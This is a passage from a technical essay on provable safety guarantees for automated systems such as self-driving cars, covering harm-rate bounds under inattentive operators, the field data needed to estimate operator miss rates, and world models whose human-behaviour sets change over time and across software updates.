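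The objection is right about proofs that harm never happens, but a proof that limits the rate of harm can remain valid even with a very bad operator. If the machine needs an intervention once per 10,000 hours and a needless intervention can't cause harm, the rate of harm is at most one per 10,000 hours, even if the operator is always asleep. That bound may be too high to accept, but it is guaranteed, and evidence about operators can lower it.

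Such evidence can come from recorded behaviour. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) notes that probabilistic driver models often rely on assumptions that real drivers violate, and uses data to bound where a driver might go. *Act Natural! Projecting Autonomous System Trajectories Into Naturalistic Behavior Sets* (2024) draws a boundary around recorded human driving so that automated cars can imitate it. It assumes the recordings show "well-behaved" people, which makes sense for imitation, but a safety argument also needs recordings of badly behaved drivers because the boundary has to include them.

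Field data are probably the best answer to the objection, but they take longer to collect as the machine improves. As in the controllability test, a company needs about 300 failures without a miss to show that operators miss at most 1% of failures. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes three million hours of driving, or one year for 10,000 owners who each drive 300 hours a year. If the car becomes ten times as reliable, the same fleet would need ten years, and the owners keep changing in the meantime. A bound of 10% needs a tenth as much data, so companies may have to settle for weaker claims about people and make the machine good enough to compensate.

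### What a world model would have to contain

People's adaptation to an AI system is one of the effects that the world model in Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues' proposal has to cover. A fixed set of human behaviours is therefore not enough, and the world model needs a set $\mathcal{H}(S,t)$ that depends on which system people use and how long they have used it. The guarantee then becomes

$$\text{for every } t \le t_{\max}: \quad H_t \in \mathcal{H}(S,t) \;\Longrightarrow\; S \parallel E \parallel H_t \models \varphi,$$

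where $E$ is the environment, $\varphi$ the safety property and $t_{\max}$ the date on which the guarantee expires.

The modeller needs a limit on how fast people will change, but doesn't have to predict exactly how. Suppose the latest measurement puts the miss probability at no more than 10%, and there is good evidence that it rises by at most one percentage point a month. A proof meant to last six months then has to hold for miss probabilities up to 16%. If the system is safe only up to 13%, the guarantee expires after three months unless a new measurement extends it.

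Software updates are harder, because each one changes $S$ and may change how people respond. Before the release, nobody has used the new version for long, so its $\mathcal{H}(S,t)$ has to be based on experience with older versions. This is reasonable for a small bug fix but much less convincing for an AI system far more capable than its predecessor, since people may rely on it for things they never trusted the old one to do. Developers could release such a system to a small group first and assume that the human catches none of its errors until they have measured how that group changes.
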